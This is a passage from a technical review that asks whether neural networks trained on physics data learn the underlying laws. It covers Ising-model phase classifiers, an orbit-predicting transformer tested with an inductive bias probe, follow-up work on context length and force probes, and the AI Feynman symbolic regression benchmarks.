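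Wetzel and Scherzer needed less information, since they trained only at temperatures well away from the transition. But a network trained this way can separate the two classes using almost anything that varies with temperature. The energy per spin is about −1.95 at T = 1.5 and −0.82 at T = 3, so a network could classify these snapshots perfectly from energy alone, without using any sign of a phase transition. A long chain of spins would make a good control, because it has no phase transition above absolute zero but its energy per spin still rises smoothly from −0.96 at T = 0.5 to −0.32 at T = 3. A network trained on cold and hot chains would probably classify them well and place a "transition" somewhere in between. A method with good specificity would have to reject this false positive.

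Researchers who know the order parameter also know what to compare the neurons with. Kashiwa and colleagues plotted their networks' internal values against the magnetization and the energy, which are obvious choices for the Ising model. For an unfamiliar material, researchers may have no obvious candidates. More than one quantity may also work as an order parameter. The Potts model generalizes the Ising model to spins with three or more possible values, and its usual order parameter is based on the most common value. *Discovering quasiorder parameters in the Potts model* (2025) reports that quantities based on the less common values also reproduce the known critical temperatures and exponents. Researchers who checked only for the usual order parameter would count a network that used one of these quantities as a failure.

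### Experimental snapshots

Nearly all of these tests used simulated data, but Cybiński, van Zwol and colleagues (2026), in *TetrisCNN for interpretable detection of phases of matter*, used measurements of real atoms. Lasers held the atoms in an 8 × 8 grid, where they behave like a quantum version of the Ising model. Like Wetzel and Scherzer's network, theirs averages the output of small patches, but it has several patch shapes in parallel and a penalty that switches off unneeded shapes. The penalty is a million times larger for a patch of four spins than for a single spin, so training strongly favours the magnetization when that is good enough.

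The atoms all start in the same state. As the experimenters change the laser settings, the atoms first become mixed and later settle into a checkerboard pattern. The change to the checkerboard pattern is the actual phase transition. Cybiński and colleagues ran several methods that search for a transition without labels, and took the time on which most of them agreed, 1.1 microseconds. They then trained the network to tell snapshots taken before that time from those taken after it. The network reached 99.14% accuracy using only the magnetization, with a threshold of 0.387.

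The formula is correct for that task, but the task involved a gradual change, known as a crossover, rather than the phase transition. At 1.1 microseconds the atoms are losing their initial alignment. The order parameter for the checkerboard is the staggered magnetization, the difference between the average spins on the black and white squares. This network could not have produced it in that form, because it averages over all positions and treats both colours alike. Cybiński and colleagues identify the crossover correctly because they know the theory of this system. Without that theory, a simple formula with 99% accuracy could easily have been mistaken for an order parameter. They note that machine learning has so far found few unexpected phases, although searches for unknown order in spin systems have begun.

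## Transformers that predict orbits without a law of force

A network that sorts snapshots of a magnet tends to compute the energy or the magnetization because either one helps it sort. Forces are less obviously useful for predicting orbits, since Kepler predicted orbits without them. Vafa and colleagues (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2025) tested whether a transformer that predicts orbits well learns Newtonian mechanics anyway.

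### Ten million solar systems

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems with one to ten planets each. The stars' masses ranged from 0.5 to 5 times the Sun's mass, and the planets' masses from a ten-millionth to a thousandth of the Sun's mass. The planets' average distances from their star ranged from 0.3 to 42 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun).

Every planet followed an exact ellipse, because the simulation solved Kepler's equation,

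M = E − e sin E.

Here M is an angle that grows steadily with time, e measures how elongated the orbit is, and E is an angle that gives the planet's position on the ellipse. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pulls on one another because those pulls are tiny compared with the star's.

Each training sequence lists 1,000 positions as x and y coordinates, taking the star and planets in turn at regular time intervals. Ten million sequences therefore contain 20 billion numbers, or tokens. Half the sequences use six-month steps and half use one-week steps, and a marker at the start of each shows which. Vafa and colleagues also trained a version on 1 million sequences, all with six-month steps, and got similar results.

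The transformer predicts a coordinate by choosing one of 7,000 bins covering the range from −50 to 50 AU, which worked better than using continuous coordinates. Each bin is about 0.014 AU (2.1 million kilometres) wide, more than five times the distance from the Earth to the Moon.

The predictions had an R² above 0.9999 on held-out orbits. For the six-month version, the mean squared error one step ahead was about 3,600 times smaller than the error from repeating the planet's last position. A hundred steps ahead, or 50 years, it was about 20,000 times smaller.

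But as Vafa (2025) wrote in a thread about the paper, "if you only care about orbits, Newton didn't add much". Newton's laws are valuable because they also work for pendulums, cannonballs and rockets. So the researchers tested the transformer on new problems.

### The inductive bias probe with two states

The test is easiest to follow in a world with only two states. One of Vafa and colleagues' other test systems is a counter that moves along a line of squares. With two squares, the counter starts on square 1 and can move right, move left or stay, as long as it remains on the line. They trained networks to predict the next move from the moves so far. The probe then checks whether such a network keeps track of the counter's square:

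1. Give each square a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on a few lists of moves, each with the label of the square where the counter ends up.
3. Record the copy's predictions for other lists of moves.
4. Repeat with new random labels and a fresh copy of the original network.

Suppose square 1 is labeled 0 and square 2 is labeled 1, and the copy sees only the first two rows of this table during fine-tuning.

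| Moves | Final square | Label | Prediction if the network tracks the square | Prediction if it only checks for a "right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stay | 1 | 0 (given) | 0 | 0 |
| right | 2 | 1 (given) | 1 | 1 |
| right, stay | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| right, left | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both networks fit the given examples and differ only in the last row. Vafa and colleagues measure this with two scores: how often the copies make the same prediction for two lists that end on the same square, and how often they make different predictions for lists that end on different squares. The network that checks for a "right" scores lower on both, because it distinguishes "stay" from "right, left", which end on the same square, and always treats "right" and "right, left" the same, though they end on different squares.

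Both scores are necessary. A network that always outputs 0 would be perfect on the first and useless on the second. (Two squares get the same random label half the time, so even a perfect network cannot always give them different predictions. Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.)

Networks scored high on this test when the line had few squares, but their scores fell as the line got longer. With five squares, the transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68, the lowest of five network designs, although its top choice for the next move was always legal.

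Vafa and colleagues suspect that the networks track only what they need to predict legal moves. Their evidence is that the networks more often fail to distinguish two states when the same moves are legal in both. This would also explain why short lines are easy. On a line of two or three squares, each square allows a different set of moves, so the legal moves identify the square. On a longer line, every square between the ends allows the same three moves. The high scores on short lines are therefore a rather easy check that the probe can detect a state when the network tracks it.

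### The probe on orbits

The Newtonian state of a planet and its star consists of six numbers: two for the relative position, two for the relative velocity, and the two masses. Because this state varies continuously, Vafa and colleagues replaced the random labels with random weighted sums of the six numbers. They made 100 datasets of 100 examples, each dataset with its own weighted sum, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the transformer on each. Then they ran every copy on the same held-out orbits.

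For two points i and j on these orbits, the probe calculates

similarity = −(average over the 100 copies of [prediction for i − prediction for j]²).

If the transformer extrapolates from the Newtonian state, each copy should give nearly the same prediction for points with nearly the same state. To find out how similar the predictions ought to be, Vafa and colleagues fitted an oracle to the same datasets, giving it the six numbers directly. They tried both a linear formula and a very small neural network as the oracle. They grouped pairs of points by the difference between the oracle's predictions and plotted the average difference between the transformer's predictions for each group. A transformer that extrapolated like the oracle would produce a diagonal line.

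The actual curve was far from the diagonal. The transformer often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones. This is a poor result, given that two of the six numbers (the relative position) are just the difference between two positions in the transformer's input.

### Five wrong laws

In the force tests, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer to output the force vector on each planet in our solar system. They gave it the true vectors for 1% of the points, at most about ten per planet. It predicted the remaining vectors poorly.

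The oracle for this test was a nearest-neighbour rule. It predicted the force at each point from the two labelled points with the most similar true states. The rule contains no law of gravity, yet it predicted the forces well, so ten labels per planet are enough for a method that is given the true state.

Next they fine-tuned the transformer on the sizes of the forces in 10,000 simulated solar systems. They ran symbolic regression on its predictions, with the true masses m₁ and m₂ and the true distance r as inputs, for five separate samples of solar systems. The oracle's predictions gave Newton's law, F ∝ m₁m₂/r², every time. The transformer's gave these:

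| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor | Variables missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) | m₁ |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) | m₂, r |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) | m₂, r |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) | m₂ |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) | m₁, r |

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample. But the cosine of a sine or cosine always lies between 0.54 and 1, so the second, third and fifth formulas vary by less than a factor of two, whatever the masses and distances, while the true forces in these simulations vary by a factor of about two billion. It seems more likely that the transformer's predictions had little to do with the masses and distances, and that the search returned whatever happened to fit each sample slightly better than a constant. If so, all five formulas result from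 the same failure.

Vafa and colleagues also tested three general-purpose language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They put a few force magnitudes in the prompt without saying what the numbers represented, and the models failed to work out the remaining magnitudes. Newton's law had appeared many times in these models' training data, so this experiment, unlike the one with the orbit transformer, tested whether they would recognize the law in unlabelled numbers. The test was small, and much stronger models have come out since.

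### What the positions cannot reveal

A serious problem with asking this transformer for forces is that they depend on a planet's mass, which the simulated orbits barely reveal. The mass cancels out of the planet's own motion, the planets didn't pull on one another, and the star hardly moved. Even if the simulations had included the star's wobble, the bins would have hidden most of it, because Jupiter shifts the Sun by about 0.005 AU, roughly a third of the width of one bin.

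The positions do reveal the star's mass. In solar units it is R³/T², so a planet that orbits at 1 AU in half a year must have a star of four solar masses. But a planet of a ten-millionth of the Sun's mass and one of a thousandth would follow the same path, and the forces on them differ by a factor of 10,000. Isaac Newton himself could not have worked out the force on a new planet from these sequences. (The graph network that Lemos and colleagues trained could estimate many masses, because its data included the pulls of planets and moons on one another.)

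The oracle received the planets' masses, so its success doesn't show that anyone could pass the test with the transformer's information. A fairer oracle would know Newton's law and see only the positions. It would have to assume an average mass for every new planet, and symbolic regression on its predictions should give

F ∝ M/r²,

where M is the star's mass.

This comparison helps show that the objection fully explains why the search never returned m₁m₂/r² for the transformer, but not why it never returned M/r² or anything else that falls with the square of the distance. The missing masses may have contributed indirectly, since the labels varied by a factor of 10,000 for reasons missing from the transformer's input. That makes any pattern in the labels harder to learn, although 10,000 solar systems is a lot of data for finding an inverse square.

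This problem affects the probe with random weighted sums much less. The planet's mass is only one of the six numbers in the sum, and it is at most 0.001 solar masses, while positions run to tens of AU. The mass would therefore barely affect the outputs unless Vafa and colleagues rescaled the numbers first.

### Three safeguards

Vafa and colleagues took several steps that bear on this problem, and they deserve separate consideration because they don't all protect the same experiment.

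In the test on our own solar system, the researchers scaled each planet's force vectors so that the longest had length 1. This removes the masses of the planet and the Sun from the values to be predicted. Each scaled vector points at the Sun and has length (r_min/r)², where r is the planet's distance from the Sun and r_min is the smallest recorded value of r. Missing information about the masses therefore can't explain the transformer's poor force predictions.

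Most of this test doesn't require Newton's law. The Earth's orbit is so nearly circular that the length of its arrow stays between about 0.93 and 1, so an arrow of length 1 pointing toward the Sun would always be within 7%. The transformer's input includes the Sun's position. Even a network that only continued ellipses could have learned to point at the Sun, so failure on such an easy task raises doubt about whether the fine-tuning worked properly. For Mercury, the length drops to about 0.43, so the inverse square matters more. The scaling was not applied to the force magnitudes behind the five wrong laws.

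As a second safeguard, Vafa and colleagues modified the probe. Originally, the copies made predictions for entirely new sequences. In the modified version, the researchers gave two labelled points from each sequence and asked for the rest of the same trajectory. The masses add the same amount to a weighted sum at every point of a trajectory. If the copy has learned the rest of the sum, it can work out that amount from one labelled point, so it no longer needs to be possible to infer the masses from the positions.

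The third goes furthest. Vafa and colleagues trained a new transformer on 10 million systems of just two bodies with comparable masses, each between 0.0001 and 0.01 solar masses, and recorded their positions relative to the centre of mass. Here the positions do reveal both masses. Two bodies are always on opposite sides of their centre of mass, at distances inversely proportional to their masses. Suppose one is 0.25 AU from the centre, the other is 0.75 AU away on the far side, and they take ten years to go around. Kepler's third law gives a total mass of 1³/10² = 0.01 solar masses, and the distances divide it into 0.0075 and 0.0025. (The bins blur this for very close or very unequal pairs, but not for most.)

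This transformer also did badly, even on the modified probe. Symbolic regression on its force predictions gave

F ∝ m₁/eʳ.

This formula is a little better than the earlier ones, since the force grows with one of the masses and shrinks with distance, but it is still badly wrong. Its force falls by a factor of about 22,000 between 10 and 20 AU, while the true force falls by a factor of four. The formula also treats the two bodies differently, although nothing in the data distinguishes them.

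The two-body run is the best answer to the objection about masses. The transformer could have inferred both masses in that run but did no better, which would still need explaining even if the five wrong laws were discounted completely.

### What this says about the inside of the model

The experiments support the behavioural claim that these transformers, when fine-tuned on a small amount of data about a Newtonian quantity, do not extrapolate as Newtonian mechanics implies. This finding is relevant to anyone who hopes to use such a model as a starting point for new physics problems, and it is discouraging.

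The probe is much weaker evidence of what the activations contain. Vafa and colleagues chose not to examine them, on the grounds that the internals of large models are hard to understand and may not predict how a model behaves on new data. A transformer could compute a planet's velocity or acceleration in one of its middle layers and still fail the probe, if fine-tuning could fit 100 examples more easily using something else.

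The oracles can't rule this out because they were a linear formula, a very small network and a nearest-neighbour rule. They establish that the labels are sufficient for a method that takes the state as its input, but not that fine-tuning would bring out a state encoded in a network of 109 million weights. To test that, researchers could run the same procedure on a large transformer already known to compute the Newtonian state. If that transformer also failed, the fault would lie in the probe. Until someone does this, the probe's sensitivity on orbits is unknown.

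There is also no particular reason to expect this model to represent forces. The simulation that produced its data didn't calculate any, and every orbit was a perfect ellipse, so Newton's description would not have helped a network predict the orbits any better than Kepler's. The experiment was still a fair test of whether prediction alone leads to Newton's laws, but the model's failure to learn them is evidence about training on data like these. A 2026 reanalysis by Liu and colleagues found that what such models represent depends on training choices, including how much of the past they receive as input.

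### An earlier learner that did without Newton's laws

Qin (2019), in *Machine learning and serving of discrete field theories*, had already predicted orbits without Newton's laws, using a tiny network with two hidden layers of 40 neurons. The training data were simulated orbits of Mercury, Venus, Earth, Mars, Ceres and Jupiter, sampled about every three days. As in the transformer's data, only the Sun's gravity acted on each body.

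The method relies on the principle of least action, which says that an object's path makes a certain total, the action, stationary: a small change to any point along the way leaves the total almost unchanged. Qin's network computes a number L from two successive positions, and the action is the sum of these numbers along the orbit. For three successive positions p₀, p₁ and p₂, the principle requires

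∂L(p₀, p₁)/∂p₁ + ∂L(p₁, p₂)/∂p₁ = 0.

Training adjusts the network until this equation holds as closely as possible all along the six orbits. To predict a new orbit, the program takes two starting positions, solves the equation for the third, and repeats.

A network that always output the same number would satisfy the equation for any data, so a low training error proves little. Qin therefore tested the network's predictions by simulating objects launched at various speeds from the orbits of Earth and Mercury. The network had trained only on ellipses, but it correctly predicted longer ellipses and orbits that escape the Sun. Its predictions became slightly less accurate beyond about 7 AU, where there were no training data. This suggests that the network had learned how planets move in a particular region of space rather than a formula that holds everywhere.

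Qin was not trying to recover Newton's laws and did not extract an equation. The paper claims that the method assumes nothing about physics except that some field theory, meaning a theory with an action of this kind, governs the data. This is true as far as the law of gravity goes, but the assumption does a lot of work. In the simplest case, L is the kinetic energy minus a potential energy V, and for an object of unit mass the equation above becomes

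p₂ = 2p₁ − p₀ − (time step)² × (slope of V at p₁).

This is the Newtonian way to predict an orbit, in which the acceleration is minus the slope of V. Qin's network could learn a more general L, but the next position still had to follow from the last two by a fixed rule. Unlike the transformer, it had no long record of earlier positions to fit an ellipse to.

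## How training choices changed what the orbit models represented

Vafa and colleagues judged their orbit transformer by how it behaved after fine-tuning and did not examine its activations. In a reply at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Liu and colleagues probed the released model and trained their own transformers to learn why no force law had appeared. They blame three training choices: the way positions enter the network, the lack of errors in the training histories, and the number of past positions the network can use.

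### Seven thousand unrelated bins

The original transformer represents each of its 7,000 coordinate bins with a separate embedding, a list of 768 numbers that starts out random. Before training, the embeddings of neighbouring bins are therefore no more related than those of bins on opposite sides of the star, so the network has to learn the order of the bins from the orbits.

Liu and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the trained embeddings and got an R² of about 0.86 for both x and y. The 7,000 bin positions have a standard deviation of about 29 AU, so the probe's typical error is about 11 AU, which is more than the distance from the Sun to Saturn. When the researchers plotted a circular orbit from the probe's predictions, it broke up into four fuzzy clouds.

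They overstate the problem when they argue that the poor map is a "deal breaker" because a network can't compute a force without distances. They probed only the embeddings, and later layers can rearrange what the embeddings contain. They also concede that the network might store the map nonlinearly. The network could hardly have predicted orbits with an R² above 0.9999 without information about where the planets were.

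To find out what makes a good map, they trained small transformers on sine waves and varied the number of bins V and the number of training tokens D. The results fitted

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15,

so more data improves the map and more bins make it worse. They fitted this formula to runs with at most 1,024 bins and about 100,000 tokens. For 7,000 bins and 20 billion tokens, it would put 1 − R² below a millionth, while the released model's value was 0.14. Liu and colleagues do report that the improvement slows sharply on large data sets, but this means that having too many bins for the data is only part of the explanation. Using far fewer bins helped a lot in their tests. With just 128 bins over the original 100 AU, however, the Earth's whole orbit would span only four of them.

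### Continuous coordinates and noisy histories

A simpler solution is to feed in x and y as ordinary numbers, so the network doesn't have to learn a map. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues reproduced the problem on a simpler data set of one planet orbiting a fixed star. They set GM to 1, varied the size, shape and orientation of the orbit, and recorded 100 positions at time steps of 0.2. The network received the first 50 positions and predicted the 51st, then added each prediction to its input to predict the next. Small errors built up until the planet fell into the star or flew off to infinity. Bins limit this buildup because every prediction must be one of a fixed set of values.

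Their second change was to add noise to the past positions during training while keeping the true next position as the target. The network then learns to predict from slightly wrong histories like the ones it produces itself. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 worked best. When the noise level and the number of bins were both tuned, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins on every size of data set. Without noise, bins could give better predictions when there was a lot of data, which may be why Vafa and colleagues preferred them.

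### One hundred past positions or two

These two changes improved the predictions, but a precise force still didn't appear. Liu and colleagues then varied the context length, the number of past positions the network can use, and probed every layer for two sets of quantities. The Newtonian set was the size of the force and its two components. The Keplerian set was half the lengths of the ellipse's long and short axes, and the two components of the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector, which points along the long axis and shows how elongated the ellipse is. The table gives approximate scores from the best layer.

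| Past positions | R² for ellipse parameters | R² for force | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.9 | Lower |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.999 | Higher |

At context lengths in between, the scores moved steadily from one pattern to the other. Liu and colleagues conclude that a long context produces a Keplerian network and a short context produces a Newtonian one.

The researchers tried a context of two positions because they knew that Newton's equation of motion is second-order, so the next position depends on the last two. Someone who didn't know this could still have tried several context lengths, but would probably have kept the model with the lowest prediction error, which was the Keplerian one. Preferring the two-point network requires another reason, such as a belief that laws of nature are local in time. That belief has a good record in physics, but it didn't come from these data.

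In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a blog post about the work, Liu claims that the transformer of Vafa and colleagues was learning Kepler's laws. The evidence is indirect, because the ellipse parameters came from Liu's own 100-point networks, which had continuous coordinates and different training data, and the paper probes only the embeddings of the released model. Liu also suggests training on more varied systems, since continuing an ellipse is useless for predicting chaotic motion, while Newton's laws cover both elliptical and chaotic motion. This would avoid limiting the context, which Liu considers undesirable for tasks that need long-term consistency, such as generating video.

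A small, unreviewed follow-up has reproduced the Keplerian half of the result. Yang (2026), in *Drawing Auxiliary Lines*, subtracted the ellipse score from the force score of a 100-point transformer and got −0.273. Adding features from a graph network to the transformer's input raised the difference to −0.115, so the ellipse score was still higher. The scores for the force components rose to 0.86 and 0.88, but Liu and colleagues did at least as well with a plain 100-point network, so it is hard to tell how much the graph network contributed.

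### What a two-point predictor has to compute

The appearance of a force in the two-point network is less surprising than it sounds. As before, the Newtonian rule for a short time step h is

r(t + h) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − h) + a(t)h²,

where r is the position and a the acceleration. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line. A network that sees only r(t) and r(t − h) must add a correction for the bending of the path, and this correction is approximately the acceleration times h².

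For a circular orbit with r = 1, GM = 1 and h = 0.2, the acceleration is 1, so a(t)h² is 0.0400. The exact correction is 2(1 − cos 0.2) = 0.0399, so a network that predicts this orbit accurately has calculated the acceleration to within about 0.3%, apart from a constant factor, whatever method it uses internally.

A linear probe can take advantage of this because the predicted position is roughly a weighted sum of the network's last activations. If the two input positions can also be read from those activations, the probe can subtract 2r(t) − r(t − h) from the prediction to get the correction. It would then score well on the components of the force even if the network never calculated a force as a separate step.

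The approximation fails when the planet passes close to the star. The tightest orbit in the data has a long axis of length 1 and an eccentricity of 0.8, so its closest distance is 0.1 and the acceleration there is 100. The approximate correction a(t)h² is then 4.0, but the exact correction from Kepler's equation is only 0.78. The planet moves around the star so quickly that the acceleration changes greatly within one step.

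These close passes strongly affect the probe's score because the strongest force in the data is about 1,300 times the weakest, and R² depends mostly on predicting the largest values accurately. A score of 0.999 therefore suggests that the probe found something closer to the true force than the correction alone. But with GM fixed, the force depends only on the planet's position, and the hidden layers may contain enough different functions of position for a linear probe to combine them into an inverse square. This doesn't work equally well with every network, as the score of 0.9 for the 100-point network shows. Liu and colleagues did not alter the activations to test whether the two-point network uses the force.

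Because they fixed GM, they also didn't test how the force depends on mass. Fixing GM is the reason two positions were enough. If the star's mass varied, as it did in the original data, orbits that share the same two positions could continue differently, so the network would need at least a third position. Three past positions give the acceleration at the middle one, which gives GM, and the network could then use GM to calculate the acceleration at the latest position.

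The calculation also helps explain why networks predicted better with a longer context. Noise of 0.1 in each position would shift the straight-line part, 2r(t) − r(t − h), by about 0.22 in each coordinate, which is more than five times the acceleration's contribution on the circular orbit. A network with 100 positions can average out much of the noise when it fits an ellipse. Liu and colleagues also attribute the better predictions to the Keplerian method being more tolerant of noise.

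### Three candidate methods for a mass on a spring

Ziming Liu had already worked on a study that went beyond decoding, using an easier system. Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers Model Physics?*, trained 25 small transformers to predict the position x and velocity v of a mass on a spring. Each series had its own frequency ω and time step Δt, so the network had to work out how the system moves from the earlier points. They listed three numerical methods that it might use:

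- A linear multistep method combines the rates of change at several recent moments.
- A Taylor expansion uses the latest state and a series of increasingly small corrections.
- The matrix exponential converts the latest state into the next one exactly, with x_next = x cos(ωΔt) + (v/ω) sin(ωΔt) and a similar formula for v.

Each method would require the network to calculate a different 2 × 2 matrix of coefficients as an intermediate step. Kantamneni and colleagues looked for each matrix using four criteria. The first two, which are correlational, are whether a probe can read the matrix and whether networks in which it is easier to read also predict better. For the third, they reversed the probe and measured how much of the variation in the activations the matrix explains, which they count as weak causal evidence. For the fourth, they intervened by replacing a layer's activations with ones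 reconstructed from the matrix alone, then checked whether the network could still predict better than guessing.

| Criterion | Multistep | Taylor | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe score (R²) | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Correlation between readability and accuracy | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Largest share of activations explained | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Networks that still beat guessing | 11 of 25 | 11 of 25 | 18 of 25 |

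The matrix exponential did best on every criterion. This makes sense because some time steps were as long as a full period of the spring, and the other two methods are accurate only for short ones. Kantamneni and colleagues also changed Δt in the matrix before reconstructing the activations, and the network's predictions changed largely as if the time step had been different.

The two losing methods also had respectable probe scores, and the researchers' most useful control addresses this. They generated artificial activations from the matrix exponential alone and probed them for the other two methods' matrices. The scores were close to those from the real networks. A probe can therefore recover a quantity merely because it is related to one that the network uses.

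The study also shows that the results depend on the list of candidate methods. When Kantamneni and colleagues added damping, which makes the oscillations die away, the best probe score dropped to 0.54, and the three methods together explained less than a quarter of the variation in the activations. They suspect that the networks may have used a method that wasn't on the list.

The spring networks don't fit neatly into either of Liu and colleagues' categories. If the matrix exponential is the right explanation, they use the long history to infer how the system behaves, and then only the latest state to compute the next step. A transformer with a long record of orbits around stars of different masses could similarly infer GM from the record and then compute the force at the latest position, instead of fitting an ellipse.

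### Decoding, intervention and fine-tuning

Different tests of the same orbit model can lead to opposite conclusions. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the force experiment of Vafa and colleagues with a transformer of the same size. A linear probe on its frozen activations predicted forces that correlated with the true forces at 0.91, compared with 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw inputs. After they fine-tuned the whole network to output forces, the correlation was only 0.05.

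They conclude that the network had encoded the physics and that fine-tuning destroyed it. Among the neurons that changed most, the best correlations with speed and distance fell by about 0.15. That drop is rather small for what they call "erasure", but the deeper layers as a whole changed a lot. They also point out that the fine-tuning data contained only stars of one solar mass, while the tests covered unfamiliar conditions. The narrow data may therefore have caused some of the collapse, and more varied examples might have prevented it.

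Using a frozen probe, Internò and colleagues found that forces became easier to read linearly in later layers. This weakens Liu and colleagues' explanation that a poor map in the embeddings prevented a force from appearing, but it doesn't show that the network used Newton's law. A correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an R² of at most 0.83, and Liu and colleagues' 100-point networks scored higher than that on force while apparently fitting ellipses. The formula that Internò and colleagues extracted from the probe's output contained a 1/r² term and an additional function of distance and the star's mass. They treat that function as noise.

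Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. In simulations of an exploding star, where the networks' own predictions were poor, the frozen probes failed to recover the gas's internal energy, with errors of around 140%. Full fine-tuning reduced the error to 18%. Internò and colleagues infer that the network had learned the energy from the new labels, not from its original training.

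Interventions are meant to test whether a network uses a quantity that a probe can read from its activations. In *The Objective Decides*, Liao and Cao (2026) trained networks to predict a system's next state, found the direction in the activations along which a probe reads the energy, and replaced the value along that direction with the value from another state. For a pendulum, the probe's R² was 1.00, but the change in the output had a correlation of −0.01 with the change in energy. For an orbiting body, the R² was 0.80 and the correlation was −0.02. They conclude that the networks represented energy but didn't use it for prediction.

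This is plausible, since the networks received the full state and didn't need the energy. But a correlation near zero could also come from effects that cancel. At a given angle, a pendulum with more energy moves faster, which shifts its next angle further left or right, depending on the direction of its swing. Over many swings, these shifts could average out to no correlation with the energy, even in a network that used it.

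Whether the network appeared to use energy also depended on the output being tested. When Liao and Cao attached a new output layer trained to report a quantity tied to the energy, the same edit to the same activations gave a correlation of 0.97 for the pendulum and 0.39 for the orbit.

Other physics models show similar gaps between the information that can be read from a model and the information it uses. *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (2026) points out that a model can depend on a parameter that no linear probe extracts. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) found that physical information in a video generator was easiest to read in the middle layers, but disturbing earlier layers affected the motion most.

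Each test can go wrong in both directions:

| Test | What it asks | How it can wrongly suggest a law | How it can miss a law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding | Can a simple probe read the quantity? | The quantity is a by-product of another one | The network stores it in a form the probe can't read |
| Intervention | Does changing the quantity change the output as the law predicts? | The edit changes something else as well | The network holds other copies, or the effects cancel |
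| Fine-tuning | Does a retrained copy extrapolate according to the law? | The copy learns the law from the new labels | Retraining damages or bypasses what was there |

Vafa and colleagues chose fine-tuning because people use foundation models as starting points for new tasks. Internò and colleagues reproduced the failure, but their frozen probe suggests that it can be avoided in practice by leaving the network unchanged and training only a linear readout.

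The inductive bias probe had no positive control on orbits, and Liu and colleagues' two-point network is the best available candidate for one. Before using it as a control, researchers should intervene on its force direction to check that the network uses the force.

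## Symbolic regression benchmarks made from textbook equations

Most of the known-answer tests described so far used one physical system or a handful, which is too few to measure how often a method succeeds. Developers of symbolic regression programs easily get many test cases from physics textbooks. They take an equation such as F = μN, the force of friction on a sliding object, draw random values for the coefficient of friction μ and the normal force N, and compute F. These three numbers make one row of a table. They repeat this for many rows, and the program has to find the equation from the table alone. Its recovery rate is the share of equations it finds.

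*AI Feynman* (Udrescu and Tegmark, 2019) introduced the best-known collection of this kind. It has 100 equations from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*, with one to nine input variables each, and 20 harder ones from more advanced textbooks. Each equation has a table of 100,000 rows, and most inputs are random numbers between 1 and 5. Constants of nature, such as the gravitational constant G, also vary from row to row.

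### How AI Feynman takes a formula apart

The program they tested on this collection is the one that Liu and Tegmark later used to find formulas for conserved quantities. It works roughly like this:

1. It checks the units. Both sides of an equation must have the same units, so the program combines the variables into ratios without units, which usually leaves fewer variables.
2. It fits polynomials up to the fourth degree.
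3. It tries formulas one by one, shortest first.
4. If nothing has worked, it trains a neural network on the table and looks for structure in the network's predictions. It adds the same amount to two inputs, and if the prediction stays the same, only their difference matters, so one column can replace two. It has similar checks for sums, products and ratios, and it tests whether the function separates into two parts with no variables in common.
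5. Each simplification produces a smaller table, and the program starts again on that.

The program needs the network because a table of random inputs almost never contains two rows that differ in exactly the right way. The test for a product shows what the network is for. If f(x, y) is a function of x times a function of y, then for any fixed values c₁ and c₂

f(x, y) = f(x, c₂) × f(c₁, y) / f(c₁, c₂).

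With c₁ = 2 and c₂ = 3, the right-hand side for f = xy² is 9x × 2y² / 18 = xy², so the function passes. For f = x + y, the right-hand side at x = y = 1 is 4 × 3 / 5 = 2.4 instead of 2, so the function fails.

Newton's law of gravitation, with the distance written out in coordinates, has nine inputs: G, two masses and six coordinates. The unit check reduces these to six ratios. The program then uses the network's predictions to find that four of the ratios affect the result only through two differences, g and h, and that the ratio of the masses is a separate factor. This leaves 1/(b² − 2b + 1 + g² + h²), where b is the remaining ratio of coordinates. Its reciprocal is a polynomial, which the program can fit easily.

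### The score against Eureqa

Udrescu and Tegmark gave AI Feynman and Eureqa up to two hours of computing time per equation. AI Feynman solved all 100 of the Feynman equations, and Eureqa solved 71 (or 68, according to the paper's conclusion). The perfect score means little by itself because Udrescu and Tegmark had tuned AI Feynman on these equations, which they call a training set. The 20 harder equations are a better test because the researchers chose them after fixing the program's settings. AI Feynman solved 18 of those, and Eureqa solved three.

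Udrescu and Tegmark's tables also show that many of the 100 equations were easy. For about a quarter, the unit check left only a number to find, and fewer than ten needed the network. Without the unit check, the program relied on the network much more and still solved 93% of the equations.

AI Feynman solved 66.7% of another group's collection of rather arbitrary formulas, and Eureqa solved 48.9%. Udrescu and Tegmark explain that such formulas often lack the symmetries AI Feynman looks for. Its inductive bias suits physics, which helps if the unknown law resembles the known ones.

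They open the paper with Kepler, who spent four years and about 40 failed attempts finding that Mars moves on an ellipse, and they count the ellipse among the equations their program solved:

r = d(1 − α²) / (1 + α cos(θ₁ − θ₂)).

But the table for this equation has a column for α, the eccentricity, which measures how elongated the ellipse is. Anyone who can fill in that column already knows the orbit is an ellipse. *Rediscovering the Lunar Equation of the Centre with AI Feynman* (2025) describes a more realistic attempt, in which researchers recovered the orbit of Mars from the Rudolphine Tables after building some physical assumptions into the program. Kepler calculated those tables from his own laws, so they resemble JPL's ephemeris more than raw observations. The paper lists the reliance on experts to choose the coordinates as a remaining limitation.

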